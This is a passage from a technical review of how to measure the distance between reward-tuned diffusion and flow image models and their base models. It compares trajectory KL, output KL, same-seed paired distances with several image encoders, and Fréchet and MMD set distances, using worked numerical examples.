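Independence matters because tuning normally leaves the distribution of the starting noise alone. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the trajectory KL. The best tuned model then reweights the base model's paths separately for each starting noise:

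$$p^*(\text{path}\mid x_T)=p_{\text{base}}(\text{path}\mid x_T)\,\frac{e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_T)},\qquad Z(x_T)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big].$$

Under a memoryless schedule, $Z(x_T)$ is the same for every starting noise, so the factor that reweights a path depends only on its finished image. Reweighting therefore leaves the relative probabilities of paths to the same image unchanged, and the gap is zero. The images follow the same reweighted base model that is optimal under an output-KL penalty. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, rely on this when they use the trajectory KL in place of the output KL, which they consider unreliable to compute for flow models.

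The gap can also close away from this optimum. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) considers exact flow models, whose velocity predictions are the ones that perfect flow matching would learn from their own images. For two such models, with $t$ running from 1 at the noise to 0 at the image, the output KL is

$$\int_0^1\frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}\|v_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t)-v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt .$$

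This is also the memoryless trajectory KL in the limit of small steps. Any tuned model that remains an exact flow model therefore has no gap under memoryless noise, whether or not it is the best model for some reward. But reward tuning does not directly train the network to remain an exact flow model.

### Other schedules

When the starting noise carries information about the image, $Z(x_T)$ varies and the optimum changes. In the earlier example, the base model makes photographs and drawings equally often, and drawings earn a reward of 1. Suppose half of the starting noises lead to a drawing 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the best tuned model raises these chances to 96% and 23%, so about 60% of its images are drawings, compared with 73% under memoryless noise. The trajectory KL is 0.050 nats and the output KL is 0.019 nats, whereas both would be 0.11 nats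 under memoryless noise.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this shortfall the initial value function bias. With a deterministic sampler, the bias cancels the reward completely. Each starting noise leads to only one image, so $Z(x_T)$ equals $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$ and the best tuned model is the base model.

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, derive the exact bias for normally distributed data and a quadratic reward. Tuning under a schedule that is not memoryless moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, by amounts that depend on the correlation between the starting noise and the output. The table applies their formulas to a standard normal base model with $r(x)=-\tfrac12(x-2)^2$ and $\beta=1$, and the KL values follow from the resulting distributions.

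| Squared correlation of starting noise and output | Mean of tuned outputs | Variance | Trajectory KL | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memoryless) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The two tuned models have nearly equal trajectory KLs, but the KL between the tuned model's outputs and the base model's is twice as large for one as for the other. Each tuned model is the exact optimum for its sampler, so poor training does not explain the difference.

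Real samplers are only approximately memoryless. Dandapanthula and Boffi note that the infinite noise at the start is numerically unstable, so practitioners use milder noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero. In continuous time, the Flow-GRPO schedule satisfies their independence condition for any positive $a$. But at Liu and colleagues' setting of $a=0.7$, this depends on the unbounded noise in the first instants of sampling, which ten steps cannot reproduce. For standard normal data, the correlation between the state at $t=0.9$ and the finished value is 0.58 when $a=0.7$ and 0.11 when $a=\sqrt2$.

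Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give another reason to prefer $a=\sqrt2$ by proving that it is the only noise level for tuning that preserves the relation between the velocity and the density of the noisy states. A model tuned to the optimum at this noise level can therefore switch to a deterministic sampler and still produce the reweighted distribution.

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) instead removes the bias by also tuning the distribution of the starting noise, with a separate KL penalty. At the optimum, path probabilities again change only by a factor that depends on the finished image, so the gap closes under other schedules too. The trajectory KL must then include the KL between the two starting distributions, which the sum over denoising steps leaves out. The method also needs an extra model to generate the starting noise.

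Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, train with a deterministic sampler, which converges much faster because it avoids the very large early noise. They accept the resulting bias, which means that the fine-tuned model is not exactly the reweighted base model. Their penalty on the change in velocity is finite, but it is not a trajectory KL, which would be infinite for this sampler.

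### Unfinished training

A memoryless schedule guarantees that the trajectory KL equals the output KL only at the optimum or for exact flow models, and a real checkpoint usually meets neither condition. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* reports both KLs for models tuned with memoryless noise on three two-dimensional toy distributions, where the output KL can be estimated. Across 42 settings, the output KL ranged from about 12% to 99% of the trajectory KL.

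Trajectory KL and output KL can move in opposite directions. On a target made of eight Gaussian clusters, one model had a trajectory KL of 2.38 nats and an output KL of 2.25. Another, trained with a slightly looser limit on the trajectory KL, had a higher trajectory KL of 2.89 but a lower output KL of 0.87. On a spiral, the trajectory KL stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 when the weight on the reward rose from 0.1 to 1, so most of that distance probably came from training error rather than from the reward.

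The output KLs are estimates from 9,000 samples, using the change-of-variables formula. That formula applies to deterministic sampling, so part of the gap may come from a difference between samplers. Results on two-dimensional targets also give little idea of how large the gap is for an image generator, but they do show that memoryless noise alone does not make the trajectory KL a good estimate of the output KL.

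### The number of steps and the noise level

For exact flow models in the limit of small steps, the distribution of $x_t$ is the same at every noise level $a$, so it is easy to calculate how much the noise level adds to the gap. The Flow-GRPO weight is $\tfrac12(1/a+a/2)^2$ times the memoryless weight. If the trajectory KL is 10 nats at $a=\sqrt2$, it is 15.8 at $a=0.7$ and 505 at $a=0.1$. The output KL is 10 nats in all three cases, so the gap is 0, 5.8 and 495 nats respectively.

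The memoryless schedule gives the smallest of these values, but with a limited number of steps it can also give worse images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured how well images matched their prompts with ClipScore, an automatic score based on CLIP. Their base model scored 24.2 with memoryless noise and 28.3 with the deterministic sampler, although in theory the two produce the same distribution. After their strongest tuning, the scores were 30.6 and 31.7. The improvement was much larger under memoryless noise, so part of the change measured there may come from correcting errors that the deterministic sampler never made.

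More steps reduce such errors but raise the trajectory KL. If the squared velocity difference stays constant all the way to the image, the trajectory KL grows without limit as the number of steps increases, even after the images have stopped changing visibly. It approaches a finite limit only if the two networks' velocities approach each other fast enough near the image, as they must for exact flow models with a finite output KL.

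### A guided or unguided base

Choosing a reference also means choosing whether it uses guidance. People usually run a base model with guidance, but some methods train the tuned model to work without it, which saves one of the two network passes at each step. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, so they must choose whether to penalise distance from the guided or the unguided base model.

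They choose the guided version of the base model, with a guidance weight of 4.5, and run the tuned model at a weight of 1. They argue that the base model is much weaker without guidance, so a strong penalty on distance from the unguided version would pull the tuned model towards poor images and work against the reward.

The choice between the guided and unguided base matters from the first training step. The tuned and base networks have identical weights at that point, so the distance from the unguided base is zero. But the guided base's prediction differs from the tuned model's by 3.5 times the difference between the base model's predictions with and without the prompt, which makes the squared distance 12.25 times the square of that difference. With no reward, a penalty on distance from the guided base would train the network to reproduce guided predictions in a single pass, which is called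 guidance distillation.

Suppose a tuned model has learned only to reproduce the effect of guidance, and does so perfectly. Anyone who used the base model with guidance would get the same range of images as before, even though the tuned model would be far from the unguided base. The guided base is therefore the better reference for judging how the images differ from what people already had. The unguided base is useful more narrowly, for measuring how much training has changed the network's own predictions for a prompt.

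Zhu and colleagues' penalty is an unweighted velocity difference on re-noised images, multiplied by each image's reward, so it is not a trajectory KL. A trajectory KL also requires choosing whether to use guidance on the base model. Guidance changes the mean of each step but not its variance, so the per-step formula still works when the base model is guided and the tuned model is not. The resulting trajectory KL is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the tuned model's images from the guided base model's images.

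Zhu and colleagues' tuned model raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.93 and was the only model in the comparison with a better aesthetic score than the base model. These results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of the guided reference. Adding mild guidance, with a weight of 1.5, raised the tuned model's ImageReward from 0.98 to 1.05, which Zhu and colleagues attribute partly to incomplete guidance distillation. If they are right, some of the tuned model's distance from the guided base reflects guidance it had not yet learned to reproduce, rather than the effect of the reward.

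The result for exact flow models also need not hold when either model uses guidance, because a guided prediction is not usually the velocity that flow matching would learn from images generated with guidance. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that it is generally unclear what distribution a guided model samples from.

### When two figures are comparable

Two tuned models' trajectory KLs are comparable as measures of change in the denoising paths if the following match:

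- the base model, image resolution and prompts, with both figures in nats and averaged over the tuned models' own paths;
- the noise level at every step, the number and spacing of the steps, and the treatment of the first and last steps, where the formula may divide by zero;
- the guidance weight of the base model. Each tuned model should run at the weight intended for its users, which may differ between the two.

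Published figures that differ in any of these need recomputing from the checkpoints. The rule for mixing image and noise may matter less. *Variational Optimality of Föllmer Processes in Generative Diffusions* (2026) proves that when the noise level is set to minimise the trajectory KL, the resulting KL does not depend on that rule. The theorem concerns errors in an estimated score, but the calculation uses only the difference between two scores, so the result should also apply to a base and a tuned model.

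Comparing how much two models' images have changed is harder, because the gap between trajectory KL and output KL may differ between the models. If one model has a trajectory KL of 5 nats and another has 50 under matched settings, the first model's output KL is at most 5 and the second's could be anywhere from 0 to 50, so either could be larger. This is one reason to look at the finished images or to penalise changes in their distribution. The model with the larger trajectory KL is most likely to have the larger output KL when both models were trained close to the optimum with the same penalised method and nearly memoryless noise.

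## Distances between image pairs made from the same prompt and seed

The trajectory KL is infinite for a deterministic sampler, and even a finite value gives only a ceiling on how much the finished images have changed. A paired distance compares the images directly and works with any sampler. To compute it, run the base and tuned models on the same prompt $c$ with the same noise $z$, pass both images through an encoder $\phi$ that turns an image into a vector of features, and measure how far apart the two vectors are. Averaging over many prompts and noise draws gives

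$$\Delta_{\text{pair}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big\|\phi(G_{\text{tuned}}(z,c))-\phi(G_{\text{base}}(z,c))\big\| ,$$

where $G(z,c)$ is the image a model makes from that noise and prompt. With a random sampler, $z$ includes the fresh noise of every step as well as the starting noise.

Sharing the starting noise helps because it largely fixes the layout. In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) split the starting noise of four large flow models into a coarse part (the averages of two-by-two blocks) and the remaining fine detail. They redrew one part, kept the other and ran the model again. When they redrew the fine detail, the features that distinguished one seed's image from another's barely changed in the early steps (cosine similarity 0.86 to 0.98). When they redrew the coarse part, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero and the composition was lost.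 If tuning doesn't change how a model responds to coarse noise, the two images in a pair will have the same composition, and the distance between them will mostly measure differences in detail.

### What each encoder registers

Four encoders are common in this work, and they respond to different kinds of change.

| Encoder | How it compares two images | Responds mainly to | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
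| LPIPS | Weighted squared differences between a pretrained network's feature maps, location by location | Colour, texture, blur | That two differently arranged images show the same subject |
| CLIP | Cosine similarity of features trained to match images with captions | Subject and style | Details that captions rarely mention |
| DINO | Cosine similarity of features learned from images without captions | Objects and their structure | Changes in colour and lighting |
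| DreamSim | Cosine distance between features trained on human judgements of similarity | Layout, pose and content, as well as colour | Small flaws in an otherwise similar image |

A CLIP distance partly measures the same changes as several of the proxy rewards. The aesthetic score, for example, is a linear function of CLIP features, so tuning can't raise it without moving the images in that feature space. If the function's weights form a vector $w$, an average gain of $\Delta r$ requires an average paired distance of at least $\Delta r/\|w\|$ in the same features, so part of the distance reflects the reward gain itself.

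The choice of encoder can change which of two images looks closer. Duan and colleagues compared fast samplers with the standard 50-step sampler of FLUX.1-dev, starting each pair from the same noise. Two of the fast samplers had almost the same LPIPS distance from the 50-step images, 0.626 and 0.628, but their DINO similarities were 0.60 and 0.53. Blur can also affect the comparison. Duan and colleagues' own fast sampler, which uses about as much compute as two full steps, had an LPIPS distance of 0.60, slightly more than the 0.58 for an image from a different seed. When they shrank the images to 128 pixels a side, which reduces the effect of blur, the fast sampler's images were closer than those from a different seed.

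Distances from at least two encoders, such as LPIPS and DINO, are therefore worth reporting. If the LPIPS distance rises and the DINO distance hardly changes, tuning has probably changed the images' surface appearance more than their subjects.

### A bound on the distance between distributions

A paired distance also limits how far apart the two models' distributions can be. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance that any pairing of their members can achieve:

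$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\,\|a-b\| .$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the base model's image features for a prompt, and $Q$ that of the tuned model's. $W_1(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance over all pairings $\pi$ in which the first members follow $P$ and the second members follow $Q$. Matching images by seed is one such pairing, because each model's image features still follow its own distribution when seeds are drawn at random. The average distance for same-seed pairs, $\Delta_{\text{pair}}$, therefore can't be smaller than the minimum, so $\Delta_{\text{pair}}\ge W_1(P,Q)$ for every prompt, and the same holds after averaging over prompts.

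A small paired distance is therefore good evidence that the distributions are close, at least in the features the encoder uses. A large one is much weaker evidence that they differ. In the earlier example, tuning raised the share of drawings from 50% to 90%. If a photograph and a drawing are 1 apart and two images of the same kind are 0 apart, $W_1$ is 0.4. If tuning only turns photographs into drawings, the paired distance is 0.4 as well. If it also turns some seeds' drawings into photographs, the paired distance can reach 0.6. And if the tuned model still makes half of each, $W_1$ is 0 but the paired distance can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how many seeds have switched. (In the mirrored-noise example, where the outputs have identical distributions, it is 1.60.)

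In one dimension, matching by seed is the best possible pairing whenever both models turn larger noise values into larger outputs, because it then pairs their outputs in order from lowest to highest. There is no such guarantee for images. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) note that a diffusion model's map from noise to image closely resembles, but is not exactly, an optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible overall. Even if both models' maps were optimal, pairing their images by seed might not be. Distances measured by an encoder also differ from distances between latents.

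Ignoring the seeds and rematching the two models' images to minimise the total distance can tighten the upper bound on $W_1$. The rematched distance is never larger than the paired distance for the same images, and on average it is still at least $W_1$. But with 64 images from each model, close matches are rare in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, so the rematched distance stays well above zero even when the two distributions are identical.

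LPIPS and cosine distances behave like squared distances, so they need a small correction before they can bound $W_1$. The average cosine distance is an upper bound on the smallest average cosine distance that any pairing of the images could give, which isn't $W_1$. For features scaled to length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so $W_1$ is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{average cosine distance}}$. For example, an average cosine similarity of 0.88 means that $W_1$ is at most 0.49.

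### The distance between two seeds

An LPIPS distance of 0.5 could be a large change for one prompt and a small one for another. A useful comparison is the average distance between two images from the base model made from the same prompt with different seeds, which measures how much the images vary when only the noise changes.

Dividing the paired distance by this seed-to-seed distance gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 means tuning has hardly changed any image. A ratio of 1 means tuning has changed a typical image about as much as drawing a new seed would. The distribution could have changed, or the seeds could just lead to different images from the same distribution. A ratio above 2 shows that the distribution has changed. If the two distributions were the same, an image would on average be no farther from their common mean than from another random image. The path from one paired image to the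 other through the mean would then average at most twice the seed-to-seed distance, and the direct distance can't be longer than that path. The same limit holds for squared distances, and so for LPIPS and cosine distance.

Abdulkadir (2026) used this measure in *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning*. The base model, built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 components, had been trained on wound photographs and outlines of the affected area to generate images of wounds. Abdulkadir fine-tuned it on 572 images of ulcers in leprosy patients, using the ordinary denoising loss and no reward. Abdulkadir then gave both models the outlines of 136 ulcers held out from fine-tuning, with two seeds per outline.

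| Pair of images for the same outline | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned, same seed, each with its own prompt | 0.544 |
| Base and fine-tuned, same seed and same prompt | 0.623 |
| Base, two seeds | 0.685 |
| Fine-tuned, two seeds | 0.728 |

Abdulkadir concluded from the main comparison, 0.544 against 0.728, that fine-tuning changed an image less than a new seed did. But the 0.544 figure compares images made from different prompts, since the base model's prompt mentioned a skin lesion and the fine-tuned model's mentioned a leprosy ulcer. The paired distance as defined above is 0.623, or 91% of the base model's seed-to-seed distance. Fine-tuning therefore still changed the images less than a new seed did, but by a much smaller margin.

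Using the same prompt increased the distance. The base model had never trained on the leprosy prompt, which moved its images farther from real leprosy photographs. Matching the prompt is the right control for isolating the effect of the weights, but the resulting distance also includes the effect of the base model's poor response to unfamiliar wording.

Pairs usually kept their layout while the colour and texture of the tissue changed. Freezing the network's early layers during fine-tuning may have contributed to this. The distance between the set of generated images and the set of real leprosy photographs fell by nearly half, so a moderate change to each image was enough to shift the whole distribution in the intended direction.

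The base model's seed-to-seed distance is the better denominator for tracking a training run because it stays fixed. The tuned model's seed-to-seed distance falls if its images become more alike, which would raise the ratio even if the distances within pairs didn't change. Abdulkadir computes confidence intervals by resampling whole ulcers rather than individual pairs, because images of the same ulcer are related. The equivalent for ordinary prompts is to resample prompts.

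### Matching the sampler, guidance and resolution

A paired distance measures the effect of tuning only if nothing else differs between the two runs. Duan and colleagues measured LPIPS from the 50-step FLUX.1-dev image on 200 prompts, without changing any weights. Using 100 steps with the same noise gave a distance of 0.20, and using 4 steps gave 0.62, more than the 0.58 from a new seed. Comparing a base model at 50 steps with a tuned model at 4 would therefore give a large distance even if tuning had little effect.

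Guidance is just as important. McAllister and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at three guidance weights and found that guidance changed the results drastically before training, but the gap narrowed as training went on. If the base images use guidance and the tuned images don't, the distance combines the effects of guidance and tuning, in proportions that change between checkpoints. When developers intend the tuned model to run without guidance, it makes sense to report two distances, one with guidance matched and one with each model at its intended setting.

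Resolution matters because the noise array has a different shape at each image size, so the same seed gives unrelated noise. Duan and colleagues had to build the noise for their half-size images from block averages of the full-size noise, and guidance still led to partly different compositions at the two sizes. All images given to the encoder should also be the same size, given the effect of blur on LPIPS.

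When the sampler adds random noise at each step, the two models need to share that noise as well as the starting noise. Otherwise, differences caused by the sampler will be counted as effects of tuning. McAllister and colleagues deliberately generate pairs from one model with the same starting noise but different noise at each later step. These small amounts of noise move or swap parts of the picture while mostly keeping its layout.

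Comparing the base model with itself, by running it in place of the tuned model, checks most of these controls. The distance should be zero, or close to zero if the hardware's arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

### Finding the prompts where the models differ most

An average over ordinary prompts can hide a large change that affects only a few of them. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name for finding such changes. The tool starts from a template such as "A photo of a [MASK]" and searches for words that make two models behave as differently as possible.

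A language model proposes words to fill the gap in the prompt. Both image models process the prompt with the same set of seeds, and DriftScope compares their cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. It adds up the absolute differences between the maps and adjusts the language model's input to increase the total, leaving both image models unchanged. To save computation, DriftScope runs only the first four denoising steps, when the main structure of the image forms. Minimizing the total instead finds words on which the models agree.

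Laria and colleagues ran the search 500 times for each adapted model and kept the five most frequent words. For each word, they generated 100 images from each model with the same seeds and settings, and scored the pairs with CLIP and LPIPS. The adapted models were made without reward tuning, using either concept erasure, which removes a concept from a model, or DreamBooth, which teaches a model a specific subject from a few photographs.

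| Adaptation | LPIPS, words with most drift | LPIPS, words with least drift | CLIP similarity, most drift | CLIP similarity, least drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| ESD erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

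SPM gives the clearest separation between affected and unaffected words. When it erased nudity, the words with the most drift included "body", "goddess" and "woman", while "battle" and "boat" gave nearly identical pairs. Suppose 5% of ordinary prompts contain affected words and have an average LPIPS of 0.33, while the rest average 0.14. The overall average is 0.15, and reporting only that figure would hide the larger changes in the affected prompts. The Fréchet distance between the base and SPM models' images was also low, at 3.6. Yet when Laria and colleagues used the generated images to classify real photographs, accuracy on one of ten everyday categories fell by 18.9 percentage points.

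The results for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are much less convincing, since the two groups of words have almost the same distances. The search maximises differences in attention, which don't have to produce different pictures. This model may also have changed by a similar amount for most words. The comparison also has no seed-to-seed distance for each word. "Goddess" may vary more than "boat" from seed to seed in the base model, and an image that depends more on small details of the noise may also change more after any adjustment to the weights.

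Laria and colleagues also looked for local changes without searching for prompts. They generated image pairs for 10,000 user-written prompts and measured the average change in each of many visual concepts. Changing only the seed produced almost no average change, because increases in some images cancelled decreases in others, while most of the adapted models shifted some concepts strongly. Differences don't cancel in a paired distance, because each one adds to it. Measuring the change in each concept is therefore a useful complement to the paired distance, as is listing the prompts with the largest ratios of paired to seed-to-seed distance.

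### Same-seed distances in reward tuning

Few papers on reward tuning report a paired distance, but *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) does. Xing, Saha and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce fewer sexualised images or fewer visible defects. They compared the gradient-based method DRaFT with a version that also penalises changes outside the problem region. To compute this penalty during training, the second method generates a base image and a tuned image from the same noise, marks the region of the base image that needs correcting, and measures pixel differences everywhere else.

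| Reward | LPIPS from base, DRaFT | LPIPS from base, region penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Less sexualised content | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Fewer visible defects | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Human raters preferred the model with the region penalty, which stayed closer to the base model. Compared with the base model, DRaFT made images safer for 59% of prompts, but it introduced defects or weakened the match to the prompt for 52%. With the region penalty, the figures were 69% and 26%. Some of DRaFT's larger changes avoided the problem instead of fixing it. For example, it removed garbled text from a coffee mug.

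The 0.18 figures partly reflect a design choice, because Xing and colleagues set the penalty strength with the aim of keeping LPIPS below 0.2. They also don't state that the pairs behind these averages share a seed, although the training method and their side-by-side examples suggest it. The main gap is that they don't report the distance between images made from different seeds. Without it, 0.59 might mean that DRaFT changed images as much as a new seed would, or noticeably less. The 0.58 that Duan and colleagues measured between seeds can't settle this, because it comes from a different model at twice the resolution.

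*DiffExp* (2025) and *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) show matched pairs only as pictures, with images from the untuned and tuned models lined up by seed. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (Jacq, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its image models by reward and Fréchet distance, which compares whole sets of images rather than pairs. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports LPIPS values, but uses them to measure the variety of images rather than their distance from the base model.

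McAllister and colleagues compared their training method with Flow-GRPO at roughly equal reward and saw a clear drift in style in the Flow-GRPO images for every prompt they tried. They attribute the drift to noisier updates, which change parts of the image that don't affect the reward. Their evidence is a set of example images. Paired distances for both models at equal reward, compared with the base model's seed-to-seed distance, would show how large the extra drift was.

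## Distances between sets of images for the same prompt

A set distance compares a batch of images from each model for the same prompt, ignoring which seed produced which image. An encoder converts the images to feature vectors, and the distance measures how much the two sets of vectors differ. A paired distance also counts every change in which seed leads to which image, even if the overall mix of images stays the same.

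### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_{\text{tuned}}+\Sigma_{\text{base}}-2\big(\Sigma_{\text{base}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{tuned}}\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

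The mean term is the squared distance between the average image features of the two models. The covariance term is zero when the two models' features have the same spread in every direction, and it grows as the spreads move further apart. For a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{base}})^2+(\sigma_{\text{tuned}}-\sigma_{\text{base}})^2$. For example, if the feature is 1 for a drawing and 0 for a photograph, and tuning raises the share of drawings from 50% to 90%, the mean goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3. The Fréchet distance is then $0.16+0.04=0.20$.

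Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for two normal distributions, the formula gives exactly the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of their members can achieve. Image features are not normally distributed, and for them the formula can understate that quantity but not overstate it. The true Fréchet distance therefore can't exceed the average squared paired distance in the same features. In the example, 40% of the images have to change by a distance of 1, so the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.4, twice the Fréchet distance. The Fréchet distance can also be zero for two clouds of different shapes if their means and covariances agree.

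The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an image classifier. Passaro and colleagues report both FID and the same distance computed with DINOv2 features, because earlier work found that Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of modern generators. The two distances have different scales, so an FID of 100 and a DINOv2 distance of 1,000 may describe the same change.

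### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no means or covariances. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two images are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent tuned images and $y$ and $y'$ are independent base images. The result is large when images resemble others from their own model more than they resemble images from the other model. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, describe the same quantity another way. Out of a large class of functions that assign a number to an image, take the one whose average differs most between the two models. The MMD is that difference. With a suitable kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is not true of the Fréchet distance.

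Passaro and colleagues use a version built from a distance $\rho$ instead of a similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,\rho(x,y)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho(x,x')-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho(y,y').$$

For the photographs and drawings, with $\rho=1$ between the two kinds and 0 within each, the expression equals $0.5-0.09-0.25=0.16$. Their $\rho$ is the Euclidean distance raised to a power $b$ between 0 and 2. At $b=2$ the expression would reduce to the squared distance between the means. At lower powers it also depends on differences in spread and shape.

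Bińkowski and colleagues give an unbiased estimator of the MMD that averages the kernel over pairs of images, leaving out pairs of an image with itself. With 64 images in each set, it averages 4,032 ordered pairs within each set and 4,096 across the sets. For two identical models, the estimate is zero on average, and a single estimate can be negative. If the base and tuned images share seeds, the average across sets should also leave out same-seed pairs, since their extra similarity would make the estimate too low.

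An MMD's value depends on the kernel, so values from papers that use different kernels are not comparable. The reward-tuning results below all use the Fréchet distance.

### Base images, one prompt at a time

Researchers usually compute FID between generated images and real photographs. Passaro and colleagues use the base model's images instead of photographs to measure only the change that tuning caused, since the base model already differs from real images. If a base model makes skin look too smooth, tuning that corrects this brings the images closer to photographs but moves them away from the base model. The distance from the base model therefore shows how much the images changed. Tracking progress towards a target requires a distance like the one Abdulkadir measured between the leprosy model's images and real photographs. For prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", there may be no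 photographs to compare with.

Computing the distance for each prompt and then averaging catches changes that a pooled comparison can miss. Suppose the base model makes half photographs and half drawings for both "a cat" and "a dog", while the tuned model makes only photographs of cats and only drawings of dogs. The pooled images are half photographs and half drawings for both models, so the Fréchet distance is zero on a single feature that is 0 for photographs and 1 for drawings. For each prompt, the mean of that feature has moved by 0.5 and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.5 to 0, which gives a distance of 0.5.

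*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used this per-prompt measure on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used it on Stable Diffusion 3. Its disadvantage is that each comparison uses few images. Passaro and colleagues make 64 images for each of 256 prompts, or 16,384 per model for one prompt set, but each Fréchet distance still requires estimating a 2,048-dimensional covariance from only 64 images.

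### The sampling floor

With so few images, the Fréchet distance between two identical models is well above zero. Suppose each of 2,048 independent features has a variance of 1. The average of 64 images misses the true mean of each feature by an amount with variance 1/64. For two separate batches, the errors add to 2/64 per feature, so the mean term alone comes to about

$$2\times\frac{2048}{64}=64 .$$

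The covariance term adds far more. A batch of 64 images can vary in at most 63 independent directions, and two batches drawn separately will vary in almost entirely different ones. Random-matrix theory gives a covariance term of about 3,490 for normally distributed features, so the total distance between two identical models is about 3,550.

Averaging over many prompts makes this figure steadier but doesn't lower it. Using more images per prompt does lower it, but slowly at first. Going from 64 to 128 images halves the inflation of the mean term but lowers the total only to about 3,270. Chen and colleagues prove that with many samples the worst-case bias grows as the square of the number of features divided by the number of images. They assume that one of the two distributions is known exactly, which makes the problem easier than comparing two batches.

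Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias also depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't make the comparison fair. As an extreme example in the same 2,048 features, suppose a tuned model always produces the base model's average image. Its true distance from the base model is 2,048. Measured with 64 images, the distance is about 2,080, well below the 3,550 for a perfect copy of the base model with new seeds. The collapsed model looks closer because its own images add no sampling noise.

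Real features are far from independent. The total FIDs that Passaro and colleagues report are in the low hundreds, so Inception features for a single prompt evidently vary much less than in this example, or mostly vary together. The floor therefore has to be measured, by computing the distance between two batches of base images generated with different seeds but the same prompts, sampler and batch size as in the main comparison. *HistoFID* (2026), on generated pathology images, likewise matches the number of images in each comparison to the number in its reference.

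The two papers by Liu, Xiao and colleagues appear to report such floors. They give the base model's own FID as 216, 563 and 468 for three prompt sets with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and as 212, 558 and 589 for three with Stable Diffusion 3. These figures most likely compare separate batches of base images, since the distance of a set of images from itself is zero. In both papers, simple animal prompts have the lowest floor, and the other floors are more than twice as high. A raw distance of 500 could therefore be a large change on one prompt set and no change on another.

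The floor can also make methods look more similar than they are. When Liu, Xiao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, their method ended at 501 and DDPO at 714, with a floor of 468. By the raw figures, DDPO's model is 1.4 times as far from the base model as theirs. Subtracting the floor leaves distances of 33 and 246, a ratio of more than seven. The subtraction is rough, because a tuned model with less variety has a lower floor than the base model. Comparing two batches of images from the same tuned model shows whether this is a problem.

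Shared seeds complicate the floor further. Passaro and colleagues give every model the same 64 starting noises per prompt, so a model that tuning had not changed would score exactly zero, with no floor at all. The inflation of the mean term is then

$$\frac{\text{average squared paired distance}-\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2}{64},$$

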